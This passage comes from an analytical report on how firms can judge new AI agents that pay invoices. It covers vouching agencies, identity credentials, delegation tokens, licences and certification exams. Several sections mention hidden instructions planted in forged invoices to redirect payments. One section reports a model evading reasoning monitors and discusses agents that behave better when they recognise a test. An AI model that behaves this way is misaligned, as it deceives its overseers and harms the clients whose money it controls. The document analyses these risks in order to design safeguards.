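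In Pallais's model, beginners cannot solve the problem by paying for their first job, because wages cannot fall below zero. She adds that workers mostly cannot legally sign an indenture or pay an employer to hire them. The invoice agent's operator is a company and faces no such restriction. It could work free for three months, or even pay the firm, in return for a public report with figures. Such a trial would help an able newcomer show what its agent can do, but it would not deter an operator that planned to steal $10,000. It would also reveal less about rare, expensive mistakes than ten hours of data entry reveal about a person's typing.

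Newcomers also have to learn what employers respond to. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu studied online freelancers in developing countries and found in simulations that new workers learn this slowly and at a high cost unless someone gives them information. An operator that can send offers to hundreds of firms should learn it faster.

### Agencies that vouch for new workers

Some beginners on oDesk joined small agencies set up by successful freelancers, who usually knew them already and could profit from taking a risk on them. In *Landing The First Job*, Stanton and Thomas (2014) studied 1,126 of these agencies and 83,029 new workers outside the United States, of whom 10,751 belonged to an agency when they first applied for a job. Employers still hired each worker directly, but they could see the agency's name and average rating on the worker's profile.

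Agency members were at least 75 per cent more likely to find any work than similar beginners without an agency, and their first jobs paid about 20 per cent more. The agencies may have chosen workers who would have done well anyway, since Stanton and Thomas did not assign people to them at random. To check this, they looked at workers who joined an agency after starting to apply for jobs. These workers asked for higher wages as soon as the agency's name appeared on their profiles, and were also more likely to be hired. The rest of their profiles had barely changed, so employers were probably responding to the name.

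The advantage faded as workers built up their own records. Among experienced workers, good ratings raised hourly pay by 10 per cent for those without an agency but by only 3 per cent for agency members. Agencies were also most common in technical work such as programming, where an employer may not be able to judge the quality of a project until it is finished.

Workers paid for this backing with about 5 or 6 per cent of their wages, according to oDesk's own research. An agency could delete a member's individual ratings if the member left, which helped it keep the people it had taken a chance on. Those ratings stayed permanently in the agency's own average, so a careless choice damaged its reputation. Agencies were more likely to stop taking on new members after bad feedback. An agency that vouches for the wrong person loses business, so its backing protects an employer better than the famous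 laboratory's praise protects a client of the invoice agent.

A company could vouch for AI agents in the same way if it had some way of knowing them. The oDesk agencies stayed small partly because their founders knew only so many people. A company vouching for agents might be less limited, because one set of tests would cover every copy of an agent until the operator changed it.

The backer would also need to have enough to lose. If it took 5 per cent of the fees from an operator with 75 clients, it would earn $750 a month. At the earlier discount rate, this income is worth about $74,000, far less than the $750,000 that the operator could steal from those clients in a month. A dishonest backer could therefore profit by helping with the theft for a share of the money. If it vouched for 20 such operators and expected a scandal to end its income from all of them, it would be risking about $1.5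 million.

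## What an identity credential shows about an agent

A surety that has examined an operator's accounts, or an agency that vouches for its agents, protects a client only if the agent really comes from that operator, but anyone can give an agent a well-known name. A credential is an issuer's signed statement about an agent, such as who runs it or what it may do. The issuer signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that it came from the issuer and that nobody has altered it.

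Credentials for agents can answer four different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Question | What a credential might show the firm or its bank | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | It is the same copy that paid last week's invoices | Whether anyone has changed it since |
| Who runs it? | A company that a named person set up last spring | Whether the company is honest or could pay damages |
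| What did the user authorise? | Payments to listed suppliers, up to $10,000 a month | Whether the agent will pay the right ones |
| Which configuration is running? | These weights, instructions and tools | How well they handle invoices |

None of these answers shows that the agent is competent or honest. A swindler can register a real company, obtain the firm's permission and run the configuration described, and the agent might still pay every forged invoice it receives. According to *AI Identity* (2026), current mechanisms authenticate only the container of an identity, such as a token or a certificate, and not the model, its instructions or the intent behind its next action. An agent could pass every check, then read a forger's hidden instruction and pay the wrong account.

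Credentials are still useful because records, bonds and lawsuits depend on knowing who did what. If a credential tied the invoice agent's operator to an owner who could not start again under a new name, and the operator expected to keep the client for years, its expected loss from stealing $10,000 would rise from $480 to about $15,800. The theft would then be unprofitable.

### An identifier for each running agent

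*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to every instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747. Each ID would include an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance. It would also contain or link to information such as the developer's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created.

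These links between agents could help investigators. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates other agents to make the calls. If the telephone service records each caller's ID, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues admit that the police could often do the same through internet addresses, though more slowly, and that a scammer could choose a company that issues no IDs.

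Before relying on an ID, a firm has to know that nobody altered it in transit, that it comes from its stated author, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can largely establish the first two. The third is harder because an attacker could copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. To prevent this, the issuer has to tie the ID to each message the agent sends. The firm must also trust the author, and even an honest author can be careless. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the documentation it published with the first.

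To recover a lost $5,000, the firm needs a link to a person or company as well as the agent's number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. Someone checks who the person or company is, then links that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car's number plate to its owner. An intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only if the firm had to take legal action.

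### One permission, from the firm to a shop

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, deal with the question of what the user authorised. Their scheme extends the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Suppose the firm lets its agent buy printer paper from an online shop:

1. Someone at the firm logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token with information about the user. This is the same as an ordinary login.
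2. The firm registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The firm signs a third token, which allows the agent to spend up to $300 on paper before Friday. This delegation token refers to the other two, so nobody can use it for a different user or agent.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the shop with its order.
5. The shop checks that the tokens are genuine, that the firm has not withdrawn its permission and that the order is within the limits.

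The shop can refuse the agent's order for $340 worth of paper because it exceeds the spending limit, but an order for $290 worth in the wrong size passes every check. The limit works only if the shop enforces it.

The firm has to state its permission precisely, because a shop's software cannot apply an instruction like "buy what the office needs". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate ordinary English into formal rules, which a person then reviews. They warn that people who receive too many review requests start approving them without reading.

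The scheme helps the shop more than it helps the firm with its original problem. The law can already hold a business to a deal if the business let someone appear to act on its behalf, and a signed permission gives the shop better evidence than appearances. But the firm learns nothing about the agent by signing a permission for it, so it still has to decide whether the agent deserves one.

### Know Your Agent schemes

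Several proposals for AI agents are named after the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to check who their customers are. One of them, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), recommends that public services and established businesses make three checks before an agent takes any important action. The service verifies the operator's signature, confirms that the user's permission covers this exact action, and applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. The user then gets a receipt and can challenge what the agent did. The service's own limits matter most when the first two checks miss a problem, because a hijacked agent may still have a valid signature and genuine permission.

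KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a technical standard for checking an agent's identity and permissions. The identity company Vouched gave it to an industry body in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). The lowest of its three levels uses existing login systems. The second gives each agent an identifier that does not depend on one central provider, and lets users withdraw permissions. The third adds permanent audit records and requires both sides to support the standard. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods and the merchant could verify which agent was acting, who the buyer was and whether the buyer had given permission. The operator could have replaced the agent's model beforehand without changing the results of these checks.

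*Provable Authority* (2026) compares payment companies' protocols. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, so it mainly helps a shop identify the agent it is dealing with. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a signed mandate to record what the user authorised. The mandate matches the contents of one transaction, so it no longer matches if someone changes the order.

An agent limited to $300 per order could still spend $2,900 by placing ten orders of $290. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that checks the running total as well as each transaction, then issues a single-use credential.

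### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004, the standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, is meant to work without any central company. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes its three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell. The token points to a file, stored elsewhere, in which the owner describes the agent and lists the internet addresses where others can reach it.
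- The Reputation Registry stores clients' scores, with short labels for what each score measures. Clients can withdraw a rating, but the record of it remains visible.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the task and risk a stake on the result, or supply a mathematical proof that a certain model produced the output.

The third registry could have been the most useful to the firm, but the researchers found no confirmed deployment of it on the main blockchains by 13 May 2026. Many entries in the first registry were empty, and on Ethereum 53 per cent of registered agents had no link to a description.

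Ratings belong to the token, so someone who buys the token also acquires its good reputation. The sale is public and removes the old owner's payment address from the registry, so a careful client can discover the sale. This makes the market more like the sale of a doctor's practice than the secret trade in names that Tadelis described. But an owner who keeps the token can replace the software at the listed address without leaving a trace on the blockchain. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) notes that the card, not the computation, carries the agent's identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour.

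### Proof that a person stands behind the agent

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without showing which one. The issuer checks that the applicant exists and has not already received a credential, much like the intermediary in Friedman and Resnick's envelope scheme. South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation, so that a website for humans could also admit agents sent by verified people. If the site counted each person once, somebody with 88 agents could not pass for 88 people.

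Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that such a credential does not identify the AI system. It also does not identify the person the firm would have to sue. The credential could make it harder for a dishonest operator to start again, but only if the operator cannot borrow someone else's. A swindler who expects to steal $10,000 could afford to pay a stranger several hundred dollars for one.

### Tying a credential to the configuration

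The issuer can include a fingerprint of the agent's configuration in the credential to detect changes even when the agent's name stays the same. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If the operator replaces the model or edits the instructions, the fingerprint no longer matches and the credential becomes void.

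The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to signatures of the agent's current code and model. The system would recheck them before every critical operation, which for the invoice agent would mean every bank transfer.

The fingerprint has to come from the software that is actually running, because an operator could otherwise submit the fingerprint of a well-tested agent and run a cheaper one. Secure hardware can report which software it has loaded, or a cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced the result. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a working prototype that uses such a proof, treats the program as the agent's identity, and links it to the operator through a biometric check. However, *Internalising the Identity Primitive* notes that this ties the identity to the agent's code and not to the model's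 weights.

Tools need fingerprints as well. Suppose a tool called "submit" saves a payment for approval, and its supplier then changes it to send the money at once. The agent might keep using it as before. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a prototype that signs a credential for each tool, including a fingerprint of the description the model read. If the supplier updates the description, the system can detect that the agent's request relied on the old one. A supplier could still cause problems by changing the tool without updating its description.

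Many operators rent a model over the internet and never see its weights, so they need the developer's help to prove which model is running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks developers to announce material changes, such as fine-tuning (further training) or upgraded capabilities, which would prompt a fresh check of the agents that use the model. This depends on developers recognising when a change is material, and OpenAI failed to do so with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

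An agent's memory is particularly difficult to handle because it may change with every invoice. If the fingerprint covers the memory, the credential becomes invalid after each payment, but if the memory is left out, an attacker can plant a false bank account there without invalidating the credential.

### How large a change should count

Resetting an agent's record after every change would be simple, but it would favour large operators. Suppose an operator makes one small change a week. If it has a single client with 40 invoices a month, its agent handles about nine payments between changes. Even if all nine are correct, the agent's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per cent, and the count starts again the next week. An operator with 75 such clients handles nearly 700 payments a week, and if all of them are correct, the highest plausible failure rate falls to 0.4 per cent. Strict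 resets would also give every operator a reason to put off repairing a known fault.

Ignoring small changes carries a different risk, because a fingerprint cannot show how much a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake and replacing the whole model both produce a new string, so someone has to test how the agent's decisions have changed.

Suppose an agent keeps its record as long as each new version decides no more than 1 per cent of 1,000 stored invoices differently from the previous version. An operator could make ten updates that each change the decision on a different nine invoices, pass every test and end up with an agent that differs from the original on 90 invoices. It would be safer to compare each version with the one that earned the record.

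Even then, the total number of changed decisions can mislead. If ten of the stored invoices are forgeries that the old version rejected, a new version could pay all ten and still pass the test. The test should count forgeries and invoices with changed bank details separately from routine invoices.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving a system a new identifier whenever its underlying model changes or someone fine-tunes it. A fine-tuned system's new identifier would link to the old one, so the firm could see both the old record and that something had changed, then decide how much weight to give the earlier invoices. This seems better than erasing the record or carrying it over in full, but a small firm may be poorly equipped to make that judgement.

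### Official work in late 2026

Governments have not yet settled on a system for identifying AI agents. In the United States, the main official work is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published the discussion paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* in February 2026. The paper asked what facts an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

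One of the bodies that wrote to NIST was the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains the login standard that South and colleagues build on. It warned in March that people expect more of the identity systems behind agents than those systems can yet deliver. In August, NIST argued in a blog post that agents need identifiers and credentials of their own, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. A second post followed in October, by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and three colleagues. In November the centre was still inviting comments and had not settled whether to build a demonstration, according to the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.)

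Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. His office planned to start testing identity tools in the autumn. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) described the requirement as a "digital birth certificate" for each agent. A birth certificate records where someone came from and shows nothing about their later conduct. An agent can also change substantially in an afternoon, and its certificate would not reflect that.

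### Privacy and small operators

A system that reliably recognises an agent can also track its user. South and colleagues point out that identity providers could see which services each agent visits. A provider might learn who a firm's suppliers are and how often it orders from them. The firm could avoid this by using a different pseudonym with every supplier, but then the suppliers would have no shared record of how the agent had treated each of them. A signed statement that reveals only the facts a supplier needs is a better compromise, because the supplier can verify it without contacting a central provider each time.

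IDs can also help attackers choose targets. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that someone who knows which websites an agent often uses could plant hidden instructions there. They also worry that weaker anonymity would discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that not every agent should have to be traceable to a person.

Another objection is that ID requirements could shut out people who run their own agents, or force them to rent an agent from a large company. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest issuing IDs through an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for any website to get a security certificate. They recommend requiring IDs only where the stakes are high, as with large payments, and still giving agents without IDs some access to services. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a proposed internet standard, places a fairly mild burden on newcomers: it gives its highest level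 of trust to agents with secure hardware but lets others enrol at a lower level and build a reputation there.

### Stolen credentials and agents that stay silent

Many agents today carry credentials that work for anyone who holds them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls these the worst kind because they are easy to copy, grant too much access and depend on protections that an attacker can persuade the agent to drop. It proposes keeping each key inside secure hardware so that the agent cannot reveal it. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting such access tokens from theft.

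Locking up the key does not help if a forger persuades the agent to use it to send $5,000 to the wrong account, because the signature will still be valid. *Agent Authenticator* therefore also provides for human approval of individual actions, which protects the firm better but saves it less labour. When a thief uses a stolen ID, suspicion falls on its owner, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues advise investigators never to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

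The hardest problem is that an agent may present no credential. Some agents work inside the user's browser or phone, so the account and device look the same to a website as if the user were clicking. Loosemore advises services to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting. Dishonest operators have the least reason to declare their agents, so voluntary schemes mostly identify agents whose operators have little to hide.

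How the firm sets up the agent partly determines whether the bank can tell it apart from the firm's staff. If the firm gives the agent the bookkeeper's banking password, the bank cannot distinguish the agent's payments from the bookkeeper's. If the bank allows a separate login for the agent, it can apply the $10,000 limit to that login alone, and the firm can cancel the login in an emergency without locking out its staff.

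## What a licence or certificate can establish

If the bank gives the invoice agent its own login, the bank can recognise the agent and cap its payments, but neither the bank nor the firm learns how well the agent handles invoices. An examiner could test this, and the operator could attach the resulting certificate or licence to the agent's identity credential. Certificates and licences look promising for newcomers, because an agent with no past clients can still take an exam.

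### What an exam adds to a record

An examiner can choose the cases an agent is tested on, and so can present 60 skilful forgeries in an afternoon. If one invoice in 1,000 is a skilful forgery, an agent doing ordinary work would have to handle about 60,000 invoices to see that many, which would take 125 years at 40 invoices a month. An agent that pays one forgery in 20, on average, has less than a 5 per cent chance of rejecting all 60. A new agent could show on its first day what a record would take decades to show, provided the examiner's forgeries resemble the ones criminals send.

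An exam shows what a candidate can do on the day, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will choose to do eight months later. Human licences address this with duties that continue after the exam. Licensed accountants, for example, usually have to keep up their training and follow professional rules. Clients can complain to a board, which can discipline accountants or stop them from practising.

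A holder that loses its licence would lose every client, not only the one it cheated. This raises *L*, the value of the future income at stake, in the earlier condition for honesty, *g* ≤ *pL*. Suppose the operator has 75 clients and no running costs, and the discount rate is the same as before. Its future fees are then worth about $1.49 million. If stealing a total of $750,000 from all its clients brought an 80 per cent chance of losing its licence, the expected loss would be about $1.19 million, so theft would not pay. If running costs took half the fees, the expected loss would be about $594,000, and theft would pay.

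Here *p* is the chance that the board removes the holder, which may be much smaller than the chance that a client notices something wrong. The owners must also be unable to get another licence through a new company.

### Whether licensing improves the work

*The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* (Slivinski, 2025) reports that licensing laws affect nearly one in five American workers. The evidence that these laws lead to better work is mixed.

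Some of the best evidence in favour comes from medicine. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked doctors' scores on the US medical licensing exam to the outcomes of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a patient died in hospital were 6 per cent lower, after adjustment for differences such as age and illness. About 2.7 per cent of the patients died, so the difference is between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Practising doctors have all passed the exam, so the result cannot show how those who failed would have done. The study came from researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in the exam's reputation.

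Licensing midwives seems to have saved lives too. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent.

Benefits are hard to find in other trades. After Houston stopped requiring Uber drivers to hold an occupational licence, new drivers were indistinguishable from licensed ones in passenger ratings and in how they drove, according to CLEAR's *Research*, a summary by an association of professional regulators. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, made nine comparisons between places with stricter and looser rules. Seven showed no significant difference in quality, and in the other two, New York's cosmetologists did better than those in neighbouring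 states with stricter rules. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) found that customers on a large online home-improvement platform responded more to a professional's reviews than to a verified licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers.

A likely explanation is that passengers can judge a ride and rate it afterwards, while a mother in 1910 could hardly judge a midwife's training and might not survive a mistake. Most of these comparisons are also between stricter and looser rules, so they cannot show whether a basic exam is better than none. The invoice agent's work falls between driving and midwifery. Clients can see whether it pays bills on time but not whether it would spot a skilful forgery, so an exam would be most useful if it concentrated on forgeries.

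### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A voluntary certificate can be worse than useless if untrustworthy parties are more likely to apply for it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed seals from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, which certified sites' privacy practices. Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor. He served on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

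| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A certificate is evidence that its holder is trustworthy only if trustworthy parties are more likely to have one than untrustworthy parties. But Edelman found that 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

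TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. In ten years it revoked two certificates. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it was slow, certified few sites and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. Few of the sites it certified were untrustworthy, but this could be partly luck, because a random group of 287 sites would have contained only about seven untrustworthy ones.

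TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both sides may have been right, because they were measuring different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the seal could be accurate about privacy policies and still mislead users who took it as a sign of general honesty. A client could make the same mistake with an AI agent by taking a certificate for data security as evidence that the agent pays the right suppliers.

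### What happened when eBay raised its standard

eBay ran its own certification scheme. In 2009 it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a stricter one, which required at least 100 sales worth $3,000 over a year and very few complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, compared about 400 product categories, some of which lost far more badged sellers than others.

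Their model predicts that a stricter badge attracts more very good newcomers and also more very poor ones. The badge now distinguishes the very good sellers more clearly. It also helps the worst sellers, because some decent sellers who just miss the new standard join them in the group without a badge, and buyers then think better of that whole group. In the data, the very good newcomers did get better, but the change at the bottom was not statistically significant.

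Prices moved roughly as predicted. Over three months, relative prices rose by about 5 per cent for sellers who kept a badge and nearly 3 per cent for those who never had one, and fell slightly for those who lost theirs. Among established sellers, only those who lost the badge and soon won it back clearly improved their service in the first six months. Hui and colleagues roughly estimate the overall benefit to buyers at about 2 per cent. AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published paper, adds that buyers gained mostly in markets where complaints were common.

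Elfenbein and co-authors found that a badge on eBay's British site brought the greatest benefits to sellers with short records and in categories where few others had one. But eBay awards the badge for past sales, so someone who has sold nothing cannot get it. A new AI agent has no past work to show either, so it needs a certificate based on tests.

eBay also had a better reason than TRUSTe to be strict. It takes a share of each sale, so it loses money if buyers trust its badge, have a bad experience and stop buying.

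### Proposals to register or license agents

Hadfield (2024) points out in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* that workers have to show they are allowed to work and new companies have to register a name, an address and someone to sue, but an AI agent can start doing business without doing any of this. Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, wants agents that transact online to register, with a named person or business legally responsible for each one, and wants anyone dealing with them to check the registration. If the law later lets people sue agents directly, it should also require agents to hold enough assets to pay damages.

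Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* outlines a system modelled on the Visa card. An agent would need a licence to spend money or sign contracts, but not to help debug code. Users would prove their identity to a licensing company, and each licence would be traceable to its user. An airline would have to check the licence before selling the agent a ticket. The licensing company could revoke the licence for fraud and would shut down a hacked agent.

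Both proposals would give a dishonest party more to lose, but neither includes an exam, so the firm would not learn whether the invoice agent can do the job. In Bovell's scheme, users would also be responsible for their agents' mistakes, so a licence would protect the firm's suppliers better than the firm itself.

It also matters who holds the licence. If a regulator withdrew one agent's licence, the operator could start another copy in seconds. The operator would have more to lose if it held the licence itself.

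### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, does include tests. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing by a company that helps applicants, the standard has 51 requirements on subjects including security, reliability and privacy. Auditors review an applicant's controls once a year, and technical tests take place at least once a quarter.

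According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC's staff first help an applicant for certification to fix weaknesses, then test the agent for problems such as leaked data, unsafe use of tools and obedience to hidden instructions. Schellman then audits the evidence as an independent assessor and gives no advice. Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that the auditor has to review the code, configuration and logs of the agent in use, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* similarly combines tests with an audit.

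This is far more thorough than asking applicants to assess themselves. The tests for hidden instructions matter to the firm because a forger could use such an instruction to redirect a payment. A general standard may still not test whether the agent can recognise a forged invoice with no hidden instruction, so the firm should ask to see the test cases.

Applicants appear to pay for certification, since Schellman calls the companies that use its certification services clients. AIUC also helps applicants prepare for tests that it then runs itself. It has financial ties to the AI industry too. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's first $15 million came from investors including Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic.

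AIUC links certification to insurance. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, presents the argument that this gives the tester something to lose when a certified agent fails. The strength of that argument depends on who pays the claims. If insurers at Lloyd's of London bear all the losses, AIUC risks their future business but not its own capital. Someone could test whether the certificate works by repeating Edelman's comparison, counting failures among certified and uncertified agents that do the same job.

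### Exams written for people

Passing a professional exam for bookkeepers or lawyers may show less about an AI agent's competence than about a person's. A person who can answer hard questions about accounting can usually also read a smudged invoice and knows when to telephone a supplier, because people tend to acquire these abilities together. A language model may be able to answer the questions without having the other abilities. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes a remark by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

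In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving models exams written for people to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which might show a number that had nothing to do with a pulse. Their main criterion is measurement invariance, which means that candidates with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. Researchers have to check this before comparing people's scores with models'. But the firm needs to know whether the exam predicts how well the model will pay invoices, not whether the model has the same kind of ability as a bookkeeper.

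In one medical experiment, language models' scores on licensing-exam questions were largely unrelated to how well they did with real users on the same topics. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned most of them a language model to help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

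Much of the difficulty came from the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But an exam that provided a complete file for every invoice would not show what the agent does when the firm forgets to mention that a supplier has changed its name.

A model may also pass an exam because it has seen the questions before. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 30 sample exams for human software testers, and two reached the 65 per cent pass mark in all of them. The sample exams are public, so some models may have learned the answers in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who receives the questions before the exam, and recommends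 secret questions with varied wording. But the questions may not stay secret for long once an examiner has sent them to an agent that runs on someone else's computers.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better when it suspects a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes the safety document that OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An examiner therefore cannot rely on reading the model's reasoning to tell whether it has recognised the test.

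Suppose an agent pays 10 per cent of the forged invoices it takes for real ones, but none that it recognises as tests. If it never recognised a test, it would have almost no chance of rejecting all 60 of an examiner's forgeries. If it recognised nine tests out of ten, it would pay only 1 per cent of the forgeries on average and have a 55 per cent chance of a perfect score. More test cases of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would only measure more precisely how the agent behaves in tests.

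An agent that recognises a test may still behave just as well at other times. People drive more carefully beside an examiner, but a driving test is still useful because someone who cannot steer will fail it. An exam is likewise better evidence of what an agent can do than of what it will do. The firm could learn more by slipping occasional forgeries into the agent's ordinary work, with the bank ready to block the payments. An auditor could also compare the agent's test results with the logs of its real work, though the logs will contain few forgeries.

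### When the certified agent has changed

A surgeon who passed an exam in June is very nearly the same surgeon in September, but an agent may have a different model by then. If an operator changes its agent every week, it makes about 13 changes between quarterly tests. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 23 per cent chance of at least one by the next test, while the certificate is still formally valid.

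For example, one of the two models that passed all 30 software-testing exams was the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025. Ul Haq and Cabot also tested the current GPT-5, which OpenAI had updated to respond better to people in distress, and it did not pass them all. It may have failed only narrowly, and its answers varied between runs. Still, an employer who required a pass in every exam but asked only for "GPT-5" could have got a version that had failed at least one.

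A certificate should therefore specify the configuration the examiner tested and which changes would invalidate the certificate. The same applies to certificates that set how far an agent may act without human approval. If the operator held a licence, the licence could also require the operator to report changes and pay for new tests. Frequent tests, like strict resets of a record, would burden small operators most. The examiner could avoid this by running a short test after small changes and a full one after a change of model.

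### Who examines, and what they may publish

An examiner paid by applicants, as TRUSTe was, earns a fee for approving them and nothing for refusing. Licensing boards can be biased toward refusal. Slivinski, who works for the Cato Institute and opposes such boards, points out that they often consist of people already in the trade, who gain by keeping competitors out. A new operator might therefore find that one certificate is too easy to get to impress anyone, and that it can't get another because its rivals decide who receives it.

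Outsiders also need to know what an examiner is allowed to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Under the arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

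In a November review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR wrote that the company had understated how much its AI research was speeding up. METR published its own estimate of the speed-up the same month, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. Readers of the assessment therefore have METR's conclusion but must take some of the reasoning on trust.

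OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope could exclude a serious problem.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. Auditors may also hesitate to offend the companies that hire them. Unless the standards or the auditors'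 contracts provide for publishing the findings, outsiders may learn only that an audit took place.

These arrangements concern developers, so they would not show the firm how the operator has set up the invoice agent. For that, the firm would depend on a certifier that works with small companies. To make certifiers more careful, Edelman suggested holding them liable for negligent certificates and requiring them to publish the complaints they receive. A certifier of AI agents could also publish how many applicants it refuses and how many certificates it withdraws. Knowing that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years would have given people good reason to doubt its seal.

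## Giving an agent authority in stages

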